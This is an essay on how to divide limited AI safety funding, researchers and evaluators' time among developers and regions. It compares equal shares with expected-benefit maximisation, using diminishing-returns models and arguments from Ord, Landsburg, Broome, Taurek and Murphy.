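# How to divide limited AI safety effort: equal shares or the greatest expected benefit

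## What is being divided, and the two rules

AI safety is work to reduce the harm AI systems may do, whether because people misuse them or because very capable systems escape human control. People, money, computing power and evaluators' time are too limited to do all of this work, so someone has to decide how to divide them. One rule is to give every recipient the same amount. A rival rule is to put each unit of effort where it is expected to prevent the most harm.

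Suppose a funder can pay for thirty safety researchers and has to place them among three frontier developers (companies that build the most capable AI models). Developer A would let the researchers study its unreleased models and would listen to their concerns before each release. Developer B would let them run tests and publish most of what they find. Developer C would give them little more than desks and the public version of its model. The funder could send ten researchers to each developer, or send most of them to A, where a researcher can get more done. But C's models may be just as dangerous, and almost nobody else may be studying them.

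The case is invented, but researchers do have unequal access to state-of-the-art models. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who feel they must join a company to work on these models. It also reports that access varies within companies, and some employees say they have little more than academics do.

### How much there is to divide

Safety effort here means money, staff, computing power or evaluators' time spent on reducing harm from AI systems. Money can buy some of the others, but slowly. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the largest philanthropic funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the funder is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in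 August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. Yet the funder names its own staff's time as its main constraint, and it sees more promising projects than people to work on them.

Computing power and evaluators' time have something like their own markets. The chipmaker Nvidia pledged computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI agents. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker that Jaan Tallinn finances, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for getting frontier developers to inspect one another under independent supervision. An evaluator who spends a month on one developer's model can't spend that month on another's, so evaluators' time has to be divided even where money is plentiful.

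The best worldwide count of staff comes from Stephen McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. He estimated that there were about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with roughly 600 in technical research at 67 active organisations and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and other non-technical work at 49. McAleese told a reader that the technical count covers misuse as well as misalignment (systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend). He estimated each organisation's staff by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and published output, then making what he calls an intuitive guess.

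The true figure is probably higher. Inside the developers, McAleese counted only teams that work on safety full time, so he missed people who do it some of the time. His count also dates from September 2025, before most of the new money arrived. One reader noticed that he had revised his figures for past years upwards and inferred that he was undercounting current technical staff by 50 to 100%, which would put them at 900 to 1,200. That inference is shaky, because part of the revision came from a change of method. McAleese now assumes that each organisation always had its 2025 staff, which inflates the figures for early years but isn't evidence that he is missing people today. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that the people working on misalignment number in the thousands rather than the tens of thousands.

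Even a doubled figure is small. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. For comparison, a commenter on McAleese's post noted that the United Kingdom alone had an estimated 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023.

No one has a total for spending. The nearest thing is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running list of philanthropic funders kept by a grantmaking platform. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both sums need care:

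- Some dollars appear twice, since Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes grants of its own.
- The 2026 column includes $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. That number is an estimate, and as of 1 November 2026 the foundation had published no list of the AI grants behind it.
- Manifund puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total at $409 million, against the funder's own $351 million, because it adds up two public grant lists that cover slightly different ground.
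- The table has no row for government institutes or for the safety teams that developers pay for themselves.

So it is a rough total for philanthropy, and the worldwide sum must be larger by an amount that nobody has published.

### Who decides, and among whom

A small number of people make the philanthropic decisions. By Manifund's figures, Coefficient Giving accounts for about 70% of the 2025 money and a little over half of what funders expect to give in 2026. The listed funders have around 140 full-time staff on AI safety, 75 of them at Coefficient Giving. A typical grant there now needs active sign-off from one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The growth in funding comes from the same few donors giving more. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), an earlier edition posted in July, reported that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a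 long time.

Funders sometimes announce a split in advance, but they may depart from it once they see the applications. The Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its main 2026 round into three tracks and expected its Freedom Track to receive $2 million to $4 million. Its recommenders allocated $31 million to that track, more than to either of the others.

Governments also decide how to divide safety effort. In the United States, two public research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation, jointly run AI Forge, which offers university teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work on the control and robustness of AI systems. In Britain, the AI Security Institute runs a fund of over £27 million for alignment research, to which Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and philanthropists contribute.

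Developers settle much of the division before outsiders get involved, by choosing how much of their own research goes to safety. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) aims to measure that share from the companies' publications. It opens by describing a ranking that people in the field generally assume, with Anthropic at the top and several Chinese developers at the bottom.

The thirty researchers in the example can also turn down the job. If twenty of them would rather work at A, planning an equal split will not produce one, and a funder that wants ten people at C may have to pay more to recruit them.

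A recipient is whatever receives a share of the effort, which may be a developer, a region, a country or an international body. The Astralis Foundation, a pooled fund with British and Swedish arms, concentrates on safety capacity in Europe and on cooperation in Asia, including China. AI Forge funds only American universities, and the AI company Mercor limits its $5 million safety fund to applicants in the United States and Britain. All three choose recipients partly by geography, whether or not anyone compared regions when deciding. Much of the effort also goes to research and testing groups independent of any developer, so a division among developers covers only part of the total.

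### The two rules

Under the **equal-share norm**, either each recipient gets the same amount or each contributor gives at the same rate. Applying the rule requires choosing a unit. Assigning ten researchers to each developer is equal by company, but dividing them equally per unit of computing power would send most of the thirty to whichever company owns the most chips.

Under **expected-value maximisation**, effort goes where the sum of possible benefits, each weighted by its probability, is greatest. Suppose researchers placed at Developer C have a 5% chance of persuading the company to adopt a safeguard worth 20 on some scale of harm avoided, and otherwise achieve nothing. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 20 = 1. A placement with a certain benefit of 2 would rank higher, and one with a 5% chance of a benefit of 60 would rank higher still, because its expected benefit is 3.

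To apply this rule, the funder has to know how much an additional researcher would add. **Tractability** is how much a given amount of effort improves the outcome for a recipient. **Marginal benefit** is the benefit of one more unit of effort, given the effort the recipient has already received. **Diminishing returns** means that each further unit tends to achieve less than the one before. For example, the first researcher at a company works on the most obvious problem, and the twentieth works on whatever the first nineteen left.

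The usual way to combine these comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. It has three factors, leaving aside how well a particular person suits the work. Scale is how good it would be to solve the problem. Solvability is the fraction of the problem that doubling the resources would solve. Neglectedness depends on how little effort the problem already gets. Multiplying the three gives the good done per extra person or dollar. 80,000 Hours built the framework to compare whole problems, such as global health and climate change, but the arithmetic also works for comparing recipients within one problem.

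Some algebra shows how the pieces fit. Owen Cotton-Barratt, an Oxford researcher who wrote a series of posts on prioritising research, argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the expected benefit of working on it often grows with the logarithm of the resources:

B = k · log(R) + constant

Here R is everything invested so far, and k measures how much benefit the work produces. With natural logarithms, the marginal benefit is the slope of that curve, k/R. Doubling R always adds the same benefit, so k represents scale and solvability, and 1/R represents neglectedness. Total benefit is greatest when k/R is the same everywhere, because otherwise the funder could increase it by moving a researcher from a place with a low slope to one with a high slope.

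In a made-up example, k is 6 for Developer A, 3 for Developer B and 1 for Developer C. C's value of 1 could be the long shot described above.

| How the funder places thirty researchers | A (k = 6) | B (k = 3) | C (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Greatest expected benefit, if the three have no safety staff yet | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Greatest expected benefit, if they already have 40, 10 and 0 | 8 | 14 | 8 |

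In the last row, the values of k are unchanged and A is still the developer where safety work is most effective, but A already has forty people. Once the thirty arrive, the totals are 48, 24 and 8, and k/R is 0.125 at all three companies. A funder who maximises expected benefit therefore doesn't automatically favour the most cooperative recipient. A highly tractable developer may not offer a high marginal benefit, and people who talk loosely about "tractable" developers often confuse the two.

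The allocation with the greatest expected benefit depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If returns did not diminish, and each researcher at A added 6 however many were already there, all thirty should go to A. The logarithm errs in the opposite direction because it makes the first researcher at any company almost infinitely valuable, so a maximiser using it will never leave a developer with nobody. That is a quirk of the formula near zero, not evidence that C deserves eight people. Cotton-Barratt was also writing about research problems of unknown difficulty, and applying the same curve to posts inside companies is a guess.

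### Sharing out help and sharing the burden

How to share out help and who should contribute to it are separate questions. People often confuse them because "everyone should do their fair share" and "everyone should get their fair share" sound alike.

Lightcone Commons, a scheme launched in 2026 that pools donors' money, separates the question of who contributes from the question of who receives. Tallinn tentatively offered $10 million to its first round on condition that other funders contributed $10 million. That condition covers only contributions, and a panel of evaluators advises the donors on who should receive grants. Three governments could likewise agree to pay the same fraction of national income into a common pool, then spend all of it at the one developer where they expect it to do the most good. They would be following the equal-share norm as contributors and maximising expected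 benefit as distributors. So an argument for equal contributions does not by itself support equal receipts. Someone who wants ten researchers at each company needs a reason that concerns the companies or the people their models put at risk.

The two questions merge when the contributor is also the recipient. Suppose a law made every developer spend 1% of its revenue on its own safety work. A company with revenue of $40 billion would spend $400 million, and a company with $4 billion would spend $40 million. Both would bear the same burden as a rate, but the larger company's safety effort would be ten times the smaller one's, and the split would not take into account where the next dollar would do the most good. Proposals that each company devote a fixed share of its research to safety follow the same rule.

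### What people have written about the AI case

Little has been written about how to divide AI safety effort, and most of it is on internet forums. The most direct treatment is a short post by Mark Xu, *AI safety researchers might be allocated too heavily to Anthropic* (2024). Xu refers to an "optimal allocation" of safety researchers between Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and suspects that Anthropic gets more than that, partly because it is a more pleasant place for them to work. Commenters disagreed about which company an outsider could hope to influence. One, who works on alignment at Google DeepMind, wanted every company building AI systems to have a good safety team, which is closer to setting a minimum for every company than to finding the best allocation.

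The exchange is useful for finding out what informed people disagree about. It is weak evidence, though, because Xu had heard but could not confirm first-hand that researchers join Anthropic without considering its rival, and some of the people replying were recruiting for their own team.

Other posts advise individuals. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* doubts that one more researcher at a frontier developer improves the odds of a good outcome by much, and *Don't just aim for frontier labs* questions whether safety talent should concentrate there at all. Both bear on marginal benefit, but a person choosing one job faces an easier problem than a funder with thirty places to fill, because the funder's early placements change the value of later ones. Older fields such as foreign aid, security grants and research funding have records of what happened when someone divided a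 budget by one rule or the other.

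## The case for maximising expected benefit

The moral argument for maximising expected value is that if a funder could have helped more people with the same money and didn't, some people went without help for no good reason. How much this matters in practice depends on how much the options differ, and in global health they seem to differ enormously.

### Ord's argument from health spending

In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2013) makes the argument about health budgets. He imagines having $40,000 to spend on fighting blindness. The money could train one guide dog and its owner in the United States, or it could pay for operations in Africa to treat the effects of trachoma, an eye infection, at less than $20 per patient cured. The operations would cure more than 2,000 people. If people have equal moral value, choosing the guide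 dog gives up about 99.95% of the good the money could have done.

Ord admits that the example is unrealistic, since few health budgets could pay for either option and most programmes have effects that are harder to compare. To compare such programmes, he uses the disability-adjusted life year, or DALY. A condition's DALYs are the years of life it takes away plus the years lived with it, with the second number multiplied by a weight for severity. Someone who dies five years early after ten years of deafness loses 5 + (10 × 0.333) = 8.33 DALYs. Ord accepts that reasonable disagreement about the weights could change a result by as much as a factor of two.

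A factor of two matters little if the programmes differ by much more than that. Ord compared five ways of spending money on HIV and AIDS, using estimates from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*. The least cost-effective was surgery for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer associated with AIDS, though rich countries consider it good value. Antiretroviral drugs did about 50 times as much good per dollar as the surgery, and preventing transmission from mother to child did five times as much as the drugs. Distributing condoms roughly doubled that, and educating high-risk groups such as sex workers roughly doubled it again, making education 1,400 times as cost-effective as the surgery.

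The 108 programmes in the compendium averted between 0.02 and 300 DALYs per $1,000, with a median of 5. Moving money from the worst programme to the best would multiply its benefit by about 15,000, and moving it from the median programme to the best would multiply it by about 60.

Ord's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. The budget is fixed, so money spent on one programme is unavailable to the others.
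2. People have equal moral value, so an equal health benefit counts equally whoever receives it.
3. Programmes often differ in benefit per dollar by a factor of ten, a hundred or more.
4. Every plausible ethical theory gives weight to consequences, especially when thousands of lives are at stake, and the other moral considerations in these cases are too small to outweigh such a difference.

He concludes that funders have a moral duty to search for the most cost-effective programmes and give them most of the money. If one programme saves 1,000 people and another saves 10,000 at the same price, a funder who picks the first lets 9,000 more people die. Switching to the second does almost as much good as raising the same sum again and giving it to the second.

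The argument depends mostly on the third premise. The figures are estimates, and the true spread may be narrower. Ord replies that even if the best programmes were ten times worse than they look and the worst were ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150.

But the factor of 15,000 compares the best programme with the worst, and nobody who favours equal shares proposes to spend everything on the worst. Ord also reports that if a funder paid for all 108 programmes equally, the top fifth would produce 80% of the benefit. A dollar in the top fifth therefore does four times as much as the average dollar, so moving the whole budget there would quadruple the benefit, provided those programmes could absorb the money without becoming less effective. For the five HIV programmes, Ord's ratios imply that an equal split would achieve about a third of what the best one could. Losing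 two thirds or three quarters of the possible benefit is a much smaller loss than the factor of 15,000 suggests, though it is still terrible when the benefit is people's lives.

Ord's evidence also does not apply directly to dividing safety effort, because he compares kinds of programme and the equal-share norm concerns recipients. A funder could give three regions the same amount and require each to spend it on the best programme available there, which would keep much of the gain Ord describes. His evidence counts against equal shares among recipients only to the extent that the best use of money in one place is much better than the best use in another. No comparable list of estimates exists for AI safety work, so it would be a mistake to assume that frontier developers differ by anything like a factor of 1,400.

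### Why marginal benefits should be equal

Ord advises favouring the best programmes but doesn't say when to stop. In the example of Developers A, B and C, the funder gained by moving researchers towards the company with the higher marginal benefit. With diminishing returns, each move narrows the difference, because marginal benefit falls at the company the researcher joins and rises at the one the researcher leaves.

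The moves stop paying when marginal benefit is the same everywhere the funder is spending. If xᵢ is the effort that recipient i gets, Bᵢ(xᵢ) is the resulting benefit and Bᵢ′ is the slope of that curve, the best division of a fixed budget satisfies two conditions:

Bᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every recipient that gets something

Bᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every recipient that gets nothing

λ (lambda) is the common level of marginal benefit, which is also how much good one more unit of budget would do. In 1854, Hermann Heinrich Gossen published the equivalent rule for household spending.

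Under the second condition, a recipient should get nothing when even its first unit of effort would add less than the last unit adds elsewhere. The recipient may be hard to help, or other funders may already have paid for the best work there. Often the budget is too small to extend beyond the recipients where effort adds more.

*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how a large funder applies the rule. Emily Oehlsen was managing director of Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, which tried to "equalize marginal philanthropic returns" across its work on global health and poverty. She imagines a grantmaker choosing between malaria in sub-Saharan Africa and childhood cancer in the United States. In 2019 malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in the region, while cancers and other tumours killed about 7,420 people under 20 in all high-income countries.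 Seasonal drugs to prevent malaria cost $5 to $6.50 per child per year. The grantmaker should therefore start with the best malaria programmes, work down to weaker ones, and fund both causes once the next dollar would save as many children from cancer as from malaria. Oehlsen notes that no existing philanthropy is large enough to reach that point, so on these assumptions a real funder would give the cancer programme nothing.

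Funders can't observe λ, so some set a bar and reject proposals that fall below it. GiveWell, which recommends health and poverty charities to donors, has used a bar of eight times its benchmark for cost-effectiveness. A larger budget should lower the bar, because the funder can go further down its list, and GiveWell (2026) describes lowering its own. In AI safety, Coefficient Giving expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to leave room for its most important bets. An equal-share norm would require a different justification for those refusals, because the rejected applicants get nothing.

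The rule applies to years as well as to recipients. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more to a safety organisation now than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and expand. If that is right, the funder should shift spending from later years to this one until the marginal benefit is the same in each.

### What an equal split costs

Suppose there are 110 units of effort to divide among three recipients with tractability 10, 3 and 1. The numbers are invented to show how the benefit lost by an equal split changes with the shape of the curve that connects effort to benefit.

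With constant returns, each unit given to the first recipient adds 10 however many came before it, so all 110 units should go there, for a total of 1,100. An equal split puts about 36.7 units in each place and gives a total of (10 + 3 + 1) × 36.7, or about 513.

Now suppose benefit equals tractability, t, times the square root of effort, x. The marginal benefit is then t / (2√x), and setting it equal across the three makes effort proportional to the square of tractability. The squares are 100, 9 and 1, which add up to 110.

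The third curve is t ln(1 + x), where t is tractability, x is effort and ln is the natural logarithm. Adding 1 removes the odd behaviour near zero that the plain logarithm had in the earlier example. Marginal benefit is t / (1 + x), so the best division makes 1 + x proportional to t.

| Benefit from effort x at tractability t | Best split of 110 units | Greatest total benefit | Benefit of an equal split | Equal split as a share of the greatest |
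|---|---|---|---|---|
| t × x (constant returns) | 110, 0, 0 | 1,100 | 513 | 47% |
| t × √x | 100, 9, 1 | 110 | 85 | 77% |
| t × ln(1 + x) | 79.7, 23.2, 7.1 | 55.6 | 50.8 | 91% |

The tractabilities are the same in every row, but the loss from equal shares ranges from 53% down to 9%. The faster returns diminish, the less a funder loses by spreading effort out, because the units moved from the best recipient would have achieved little there.

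The benefit lost by splitting equally also depends on how much the recipients differ in tractability. If the tractabilities were 10, 9 and 8, an equal split would achieve 90% of the maximum benefit with constant returns and more than 99% on either of the other curves. A funder who knows only that one developer is "ten times more tractable" than another therefore can't tell how much benefit an equal split would lose.

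On the logarithmic curve, the size of the budget also matters. With 11 units instead of 110, the best split is 9, 2 and 0, and an equal split achieves 82% of the maximum benefit. The third recipient should get nothing until the budget passes 11 units. With 1,100 units, an equal split achieves 95%. If returns diminish like this, a funder with a larger budget loses a smaller share of the possible benefit by splitting it equally.

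An equal split among three recipients always achieves at least a third of the maximum benefit, however unequal their tractability, provided that returns are constant or diminishing and no effort does harm. This guarantee fails when effort must reach a threshold before it helps. If a safety team needs fifteen people before it can do anything useful, placing ten at each of three developers will achieve nothing, whereas placing fifteen at each of two would give the funder two working teams.

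For evidence on which curve is right, Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a scientific field with the number of all contributors. The relationship was logarithmic in mature fields but followed a square root in young ones. AI safety is a young field, which points towards the 77% row, but Cotton-Barratt doubts how well a count of contributors measures progress. Funders' assumptions are a second source of evidence. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, Open Philanthropy treats returns to its own grantmaking as logarithmic by default, and in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's marginal benefit as falling in proportion to x^(−0.375). That decline is slower than on the square-root curve, and in the example it would bring an equal split down to 69%. None of these figures comes from safety researchers working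 inside a frontier developer.

The same post derives the curve by ranking everything a recipient could do with more effort from best to worst and assuming the recipient works down the list. Marginal benefit is then the quality of the next item. If the opportunities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few are far better than the rest, marginal benefit after x units of effort is proportional to x^(−1/α). The smaller α is, the more the best opportunities stand out. Total benefit follows the square-root curve when α = 2 and approaches a logarithm as α approaches 1.

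This complicates the lesson from Ord's data. Equal shares lose a lot of benefit when recipients differ widely, but they lose less when each recipient's possible projects vary widely in value, because returns then fall quickly at the best recipient and the first few projects at a weaker one may do more good than those the best recipient has left. Someone who believes that a handful of safety projects are worth far more than the rest should want to know whether those projects are all at one developer or every developer has a few.

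### Why a small donor should pick one charity

The constant-returns row describes the position of most individual donors. In *Giving your all*, published in the online magazine *Slate*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argued that a small donor who cares only about the people helped should give everything to one charity. His examples were the aid charity CARE and the American Cancer Society. If you give your first $100 to CARE, you must think CARE will do more good with it. Your gift barely changes the number of hungry children, so CARE is still the better choice for the next $100.

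He asked people who feel they have now "done" hunger and can move on to cancer to imagine a stranger telling them that he is giving $100 to CARE today. Almost nobody would respond by skipping CARE and giving only to the cancer charity, yet the stranger's $100 does as much for CARE as their own does.

The mathematics is the equal-marginal-benefit rule on a very small scale. Over a short enough stretch any smooth curve is nearly a straight line, so the benefit of a small gift is approximately

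B₁′Δ₁ + B₂′Δ₂ + B₃′Δ₃

where each Δ is the amount given to one charity. If the amounts have to add up to a fixed sum, the total is largest when all of it goes to the charity with the biggest slope. *The one charity theorem*, an informal proof of the same result, adds that being unsure of the slopes changes nothing. The donor should use a best guess. Splitting the gift makes it less likely that the donor will have achieved nothing at all, but it also lowers the expected benefit to the people the donor wanted to help.

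Felix Salmon, a financial journalist, wrote to Landsburg to object that charitable budgets aren't fixed. In *On giving to charity*, Salmon points out that most people find it easier to give $50 to three charities than $150 to one. He also imagines that an earthquake strikes Honduras after he has given his year's $1,000 to cancer research. He would find another $500 somewhere, and he would be right to. This is a good objection to Landsburg's picture of how people give. It has less force for a funder with thirty posts to fill, or an evaluator with one month free, because their totals are fixed. It could still matter for contributions to a common pool, because if governments would put more into a pool that gave something to every region, that pool might do more good than a smaller one spent perfectly.

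Landsburg's conclusion depends on the gift being small compared with what it pays for. Only a very wealthy donor could change which cause ranks first, and AI safety has one in Coefficient Giving. It recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment research. A second $160 million would presumably achieve less there, if only because Resolution would have to recruit from the same few thousand people as everyone else. At that size, treating benefit as proportional to money is no longer a good approximation, so the funder has to account for diminishing returns.

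EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification* gives further reasons to spread donations, and they also apply to a large funder. Giving to several charities makes it easier to learn about each one, and new evidence may change which one looks best. In the invented example, a few researchers at Developer C might find out whether C is as closed as the funder assumed.

A large funder should still spread its money mostly because of diminishing returns, which seldom make equal shares the best split. In the square-root example, the best split gives money to all three recipients, but the first gets a hundred times as much as the third. A reason for a large funder to diversify is therefore not in itself a reason to fund recipients equally.

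Small donors who all reason alike have the same effect as one large donor. As *Diversity In Giving* explains, if everybody gave only to the best charity, it would soon have more money than it could use well. The same can happen with careers. A researcher may be right to join the most promising developer, but if a hundred others join in the same month for the same reason, the last to arrive will add much less than the first expected to. The researchers would do better to coordinate, or at least to find out where the others are going.

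### Who gets the benefit

The most common moral objection to maximisation is that it depends only on the total benefit, not on who receives it. Its defenders reply that it counts everyone's benefit equally. Ord contrasts his method with cost-benefit analysis, which values a benefit by what people would pay for it and so gives more weight to the rich. A DALY is worth the same whoever gains it. Oehlsen's employer likewise values a year of life equally worldwide.

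Maximising expected benefit can favour the poor. Open Philanthropy assumed that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to anyone, so a dollar counts 100 times as much for someone who earns $500 a year as for someone who earns $50,000. The poorer person gets priority because the money does more for them. When helping them is difficult and costs more, the same reasoning can leave them with nothing.

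Suppose a treatment costs $10 per patient in a town and $30 in a remote village, because the nurse has to travel. A budget of $3,000 can treat 300 townspeople or 100 villagers. As long as the town has 300 people who need treatment, the maximiser spends everything there. The maximiser gives everyone's health equal weight, but the villagers can still complain that this leaves them with no chance of treatment, only because they live further from the road.

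Ord responds to worries of this kind by granting that treating a million people in a fairly rich city may be less equitable than treating a million spread between the city and poorer rural areas. But he argues that it isn't so much worse that 99% of the value is lost. His answer is convincing against a difference of that size, but weaker against a factor of three, as in the village. It is weaker still when an equal split would achieve 77% of the maximum, as on the square-root curve, or 91%, as on the logarithmic curve. Someone willing to give up a tenth of the total benefit for the sake of equality should reject an equal split in the first case and accept it in the second. Ord's argument can't settle the matter for AI safety until somebody has a rough idea of how much benefit an equal split would lose there.

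The objection may also be weaker when the recipient is a company. The treatment helps the villagers themselves, whereas giving a developer ten safety researchers mostly protects other people. If the models of all three developers could harm the same people, sending every researcher to one company may not be unfair to anyone, since everyone shares any reduction in risk. A region without evaluators or incident response, however, may leave its own residents exposed. A maximiser gives the harm to them full weight but may still find that the same effort would prevent more harm elsewhere. Equal weighting doesn't settle whether those residents are owed some protection anyway.

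## The case for equal shares

In the example of the town and the village, suppose exactly 300 townspeople and 100 villagers need the treatment. The maximiser treats only the townspeople. A funder who gave all 400 the same chance would treat half of each group, 150 townspeople and 50 villagers. Anyone who prefers the second plan has to justify treating 100 fewer people. Defenders of equal shares can cite fairness, the burdens on contributors, the need for a rule that rivals will accept, or ignorance about where effort does the most good.

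### Who has a claim to safety effort

The philosopher John Broome gave an influential account of fairness in his 1990 paper "Fairness". As Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly*, the theory is about claims, which are reasons to give someone a good because you owe it to them. A hospital might treat a surgeon first because she will go on to save other patients, but that reason isn't a claim, because the hospital doesn't owe her earlier treatment. Broome held that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength, so equal claims call for equal treatment.

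Equal treatment can mean giving people the same proportion of what they are owed, rather than the same amount. In *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, Wintein and Heilmann (2024) imagine that Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. He has promised to repay both men, so their claims are equally strong, and it seems fair to pay half of each debt, 10 and 30. If he gave them 20 each, Abram would get all his money back and Benvolio only a third.

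Broome's account of fairness is purely comparative. Romeo would be just as fair if he paid 5 and 15 and kept the rest, or if he paid nobody. Broome also thought people ought to satisfy claims, but he treated that as a separate duty. Wintein and Heilmann make this duty part of fairness and give it priority over proportionality when the two conflict. Without such a duty, a funder could be perfectly fair to three regions by sending evaluators to none of them.

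It is hard to see what claim a frontier developer has. Broome's examples of sources of claims include needs, rights and debts of gratitude. Developer C may need safety researchers, but C is creating the danger and could hire its own. Piller points out that needing an onion for dinner may give you a claim on a neighbour you have helped, but not on everyone who owns an onion.

One possible exception is that developers who jointly pay for a team of evaluators would have claims to its time. In another of Wintein and Heilmann's examples, Anna works one day a week on a joint project and Beta works three, and the project turns out to be worth 20. Anna's fair share is 5 and Beta's is 15. Claims of this kind support dividing the evaluators' time in proportion to what each developer paid, so the shares would be equal only if the payments were.

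The other exception comes from competition. Piller describes two firms that could both benefit from a public resource that only one will get, and each might rather see it withheld than fall behind. If free evaluators help a company release its models sooner, its rivals could complain that the government sent all the evaluators to that company. But the government could remove most of the advantage by charging the company for the evaluators, without reassigning any of them.

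The people AI models put at risk have a better claim to equal shares of safety effort than the companies do. They need protection, few of them had any say in whether the models were built, and governments have duties to their own residents. If these people hold the claims, it is fairer to divide effort per person at risk than per company. A company whose models can harm 200 million people would then warrant twice as much effort as one whose models can harm 100 million equally badly.

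Even then, the right division depends on what people have a claim to. In Piller's medical example, if patients have a claim to a reasonably long life, the young have stronger claims than the old, but if they have a claim to medical attention, age makes no difference. People at risk from AI might have a claim to an equal amount of evaluators' time, even in regions where evaluators achieve little. Or they might have a claim to an equal improvement in safety, in which case the regions where evaluators achieve least should get the most time. Neither claim supports directing funding to where effort is most productive.

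When a good can't be divided, Broome proposed a lottery weighted by the strength of people's claims. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood (2015), in *Broome's Theory of Fairness and the Problem of Quantifying the Strengths of Claims*, object that the weights are almost impossible to calculate. A funder comparing a small risk to many people with a large risk to a few would face a similar problem.

Broome didn't think fairness should always take priority. Broome (1994), in *Fairness versus doing the most good*, discussed the conflict between fairness and the greater good in medical rationing. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, considered a choice between saving five people and saving one. He argued that tossing a coin is the only fair procedure, but that you should save the five because the greater good overrides fairness. So his theory gives a funder a reason to accept some loss of benefit for the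 sake of equal treatment, but it doesn't settle how much.

### Equal chances

In *Should the Numbers Count?*, the philosopher John Taurek (1977) imagines six people who will die without a drug. One of them, David, needs the whole supply, and each of the other five needs only a fifth of it. Taurek would toss a coin to decide between David and the five, which gives each of the six a 50% chance of survival. He says he would do the same if the choice were between fifty people and one.

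Taurek starts from the case in which David owns the drug and could surely keep it without wronging anybody. He thinks a friend who owned it could also give it to David. But if five deaths were simply worse than one, and this created a duty to save the five, liking David would be a poor excuse for ignoring it. Taurek infers that there is no such duty. If someone tells David that five deaths are worse than his own, he can ask, "Worse for whom?" Each of the five would lose one life, as David would, and nobody would suffer a loss five times as great.

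Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, questioned the inference from what David may do to what a stranger may do. Even if you may save your own arm rather than another person's life, it doesn't follow that a bystander may save your arm and let the other person die. Taurek accepted that the bystander may, which seems to count heavily against his theory.

*Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that when the choice is between saving a million people and saving a million and one others, giving everyone an equal chance may be worth more than the extra life. But it holds that the larger group should be saved when the difference is large.

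A coin toss gives people equal chances of getting help rather than equal amounts of it, so Taurek's argument best fits effort that can't be split, such as an evaluator's one free month. The argument also requires that different people lose under each option, so it has more force when the harm from each model stays local. If all three developers' models endanger the same people equally, nobody is in David's position, and Taurek would have no reason to toss a coin.

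### Fair shares of the burden

Liam Murphy (1993), in *The demands of beneficence*, proposed a "compliance condition", under which a duty to do good shouldn't demand more of the people who comply with it because others don't. On his Cooperative Principle, you should do the most good you can, but you needn't sacrifice more than you would have to if everyone did their part. A review of Murphy's later book, *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, contrasts this with the utilitarian view that you must keep helping until further effort would burden you as much as it helped others.

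Suppose ten governments ought to pay $10 million each for independent testing of AI models, and four of them refuse. If the full $100 million is needed, a utilitarian may ask the other six for about $16.7 million each. Murphy would ask them for $10 million each, so the testing programme would receive only $60 million.

*Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) objects that people in need shouldn't suffer for others' failures either, and that they have much more to lose. That seems right here if the missing $40 million would have paid for tests that caught something dangerous. The six governments have a legitimate complaint against the four that refused, but the people at risk did nothing to cause the shortfall.

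Murphy's principle is about contributions, so even if it is right, it doesn't support giving recipients equal shares. A fair contribution also doesn't have to be an equal sum, since full compliance could require more of a rich country than of a poor one.

Murphy's argument comes closest to supporting equal shares under a minimum safety budget, where each developer both contributes and receives. But a careful company could spend only its own share while a careless one spent nothing, and the public would be exposed to both companies' models.

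### A rule that rivals can accept

An equal split is easy to state and check, since anyone can count the researchers assigned to each developer. To check that a funder has equalised marginal benefit, you would have to examine its estimate of how much good researchers can do at each developer, and every developer has an interest in influencing that estimate.

In the example with thirty researchers and no existing safety staff, Developer C had a k of 1 and the maximiser placed three researchers there. If C persuaded the funder that its k was 2, its share would rise to between five and six, even though C would be no easier to help. Under an equal split, C would gain nothing by exaggerating its k.

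Following bad estimates can also do less good than splitting equally. In the square-root example, an equal split achieved 77% of the greatest possible benefit. If lobbying led the funder to confuse the best recipient with the worst, the best would get 1 unit instead of 100, the worst would get 100 instead of 1, and the funder would achieve only 26%. That mistake is extreme, and a funder with roughly correct estimates would still do better than an equal split. Companies could also lobby over who qualifies for an equal share.

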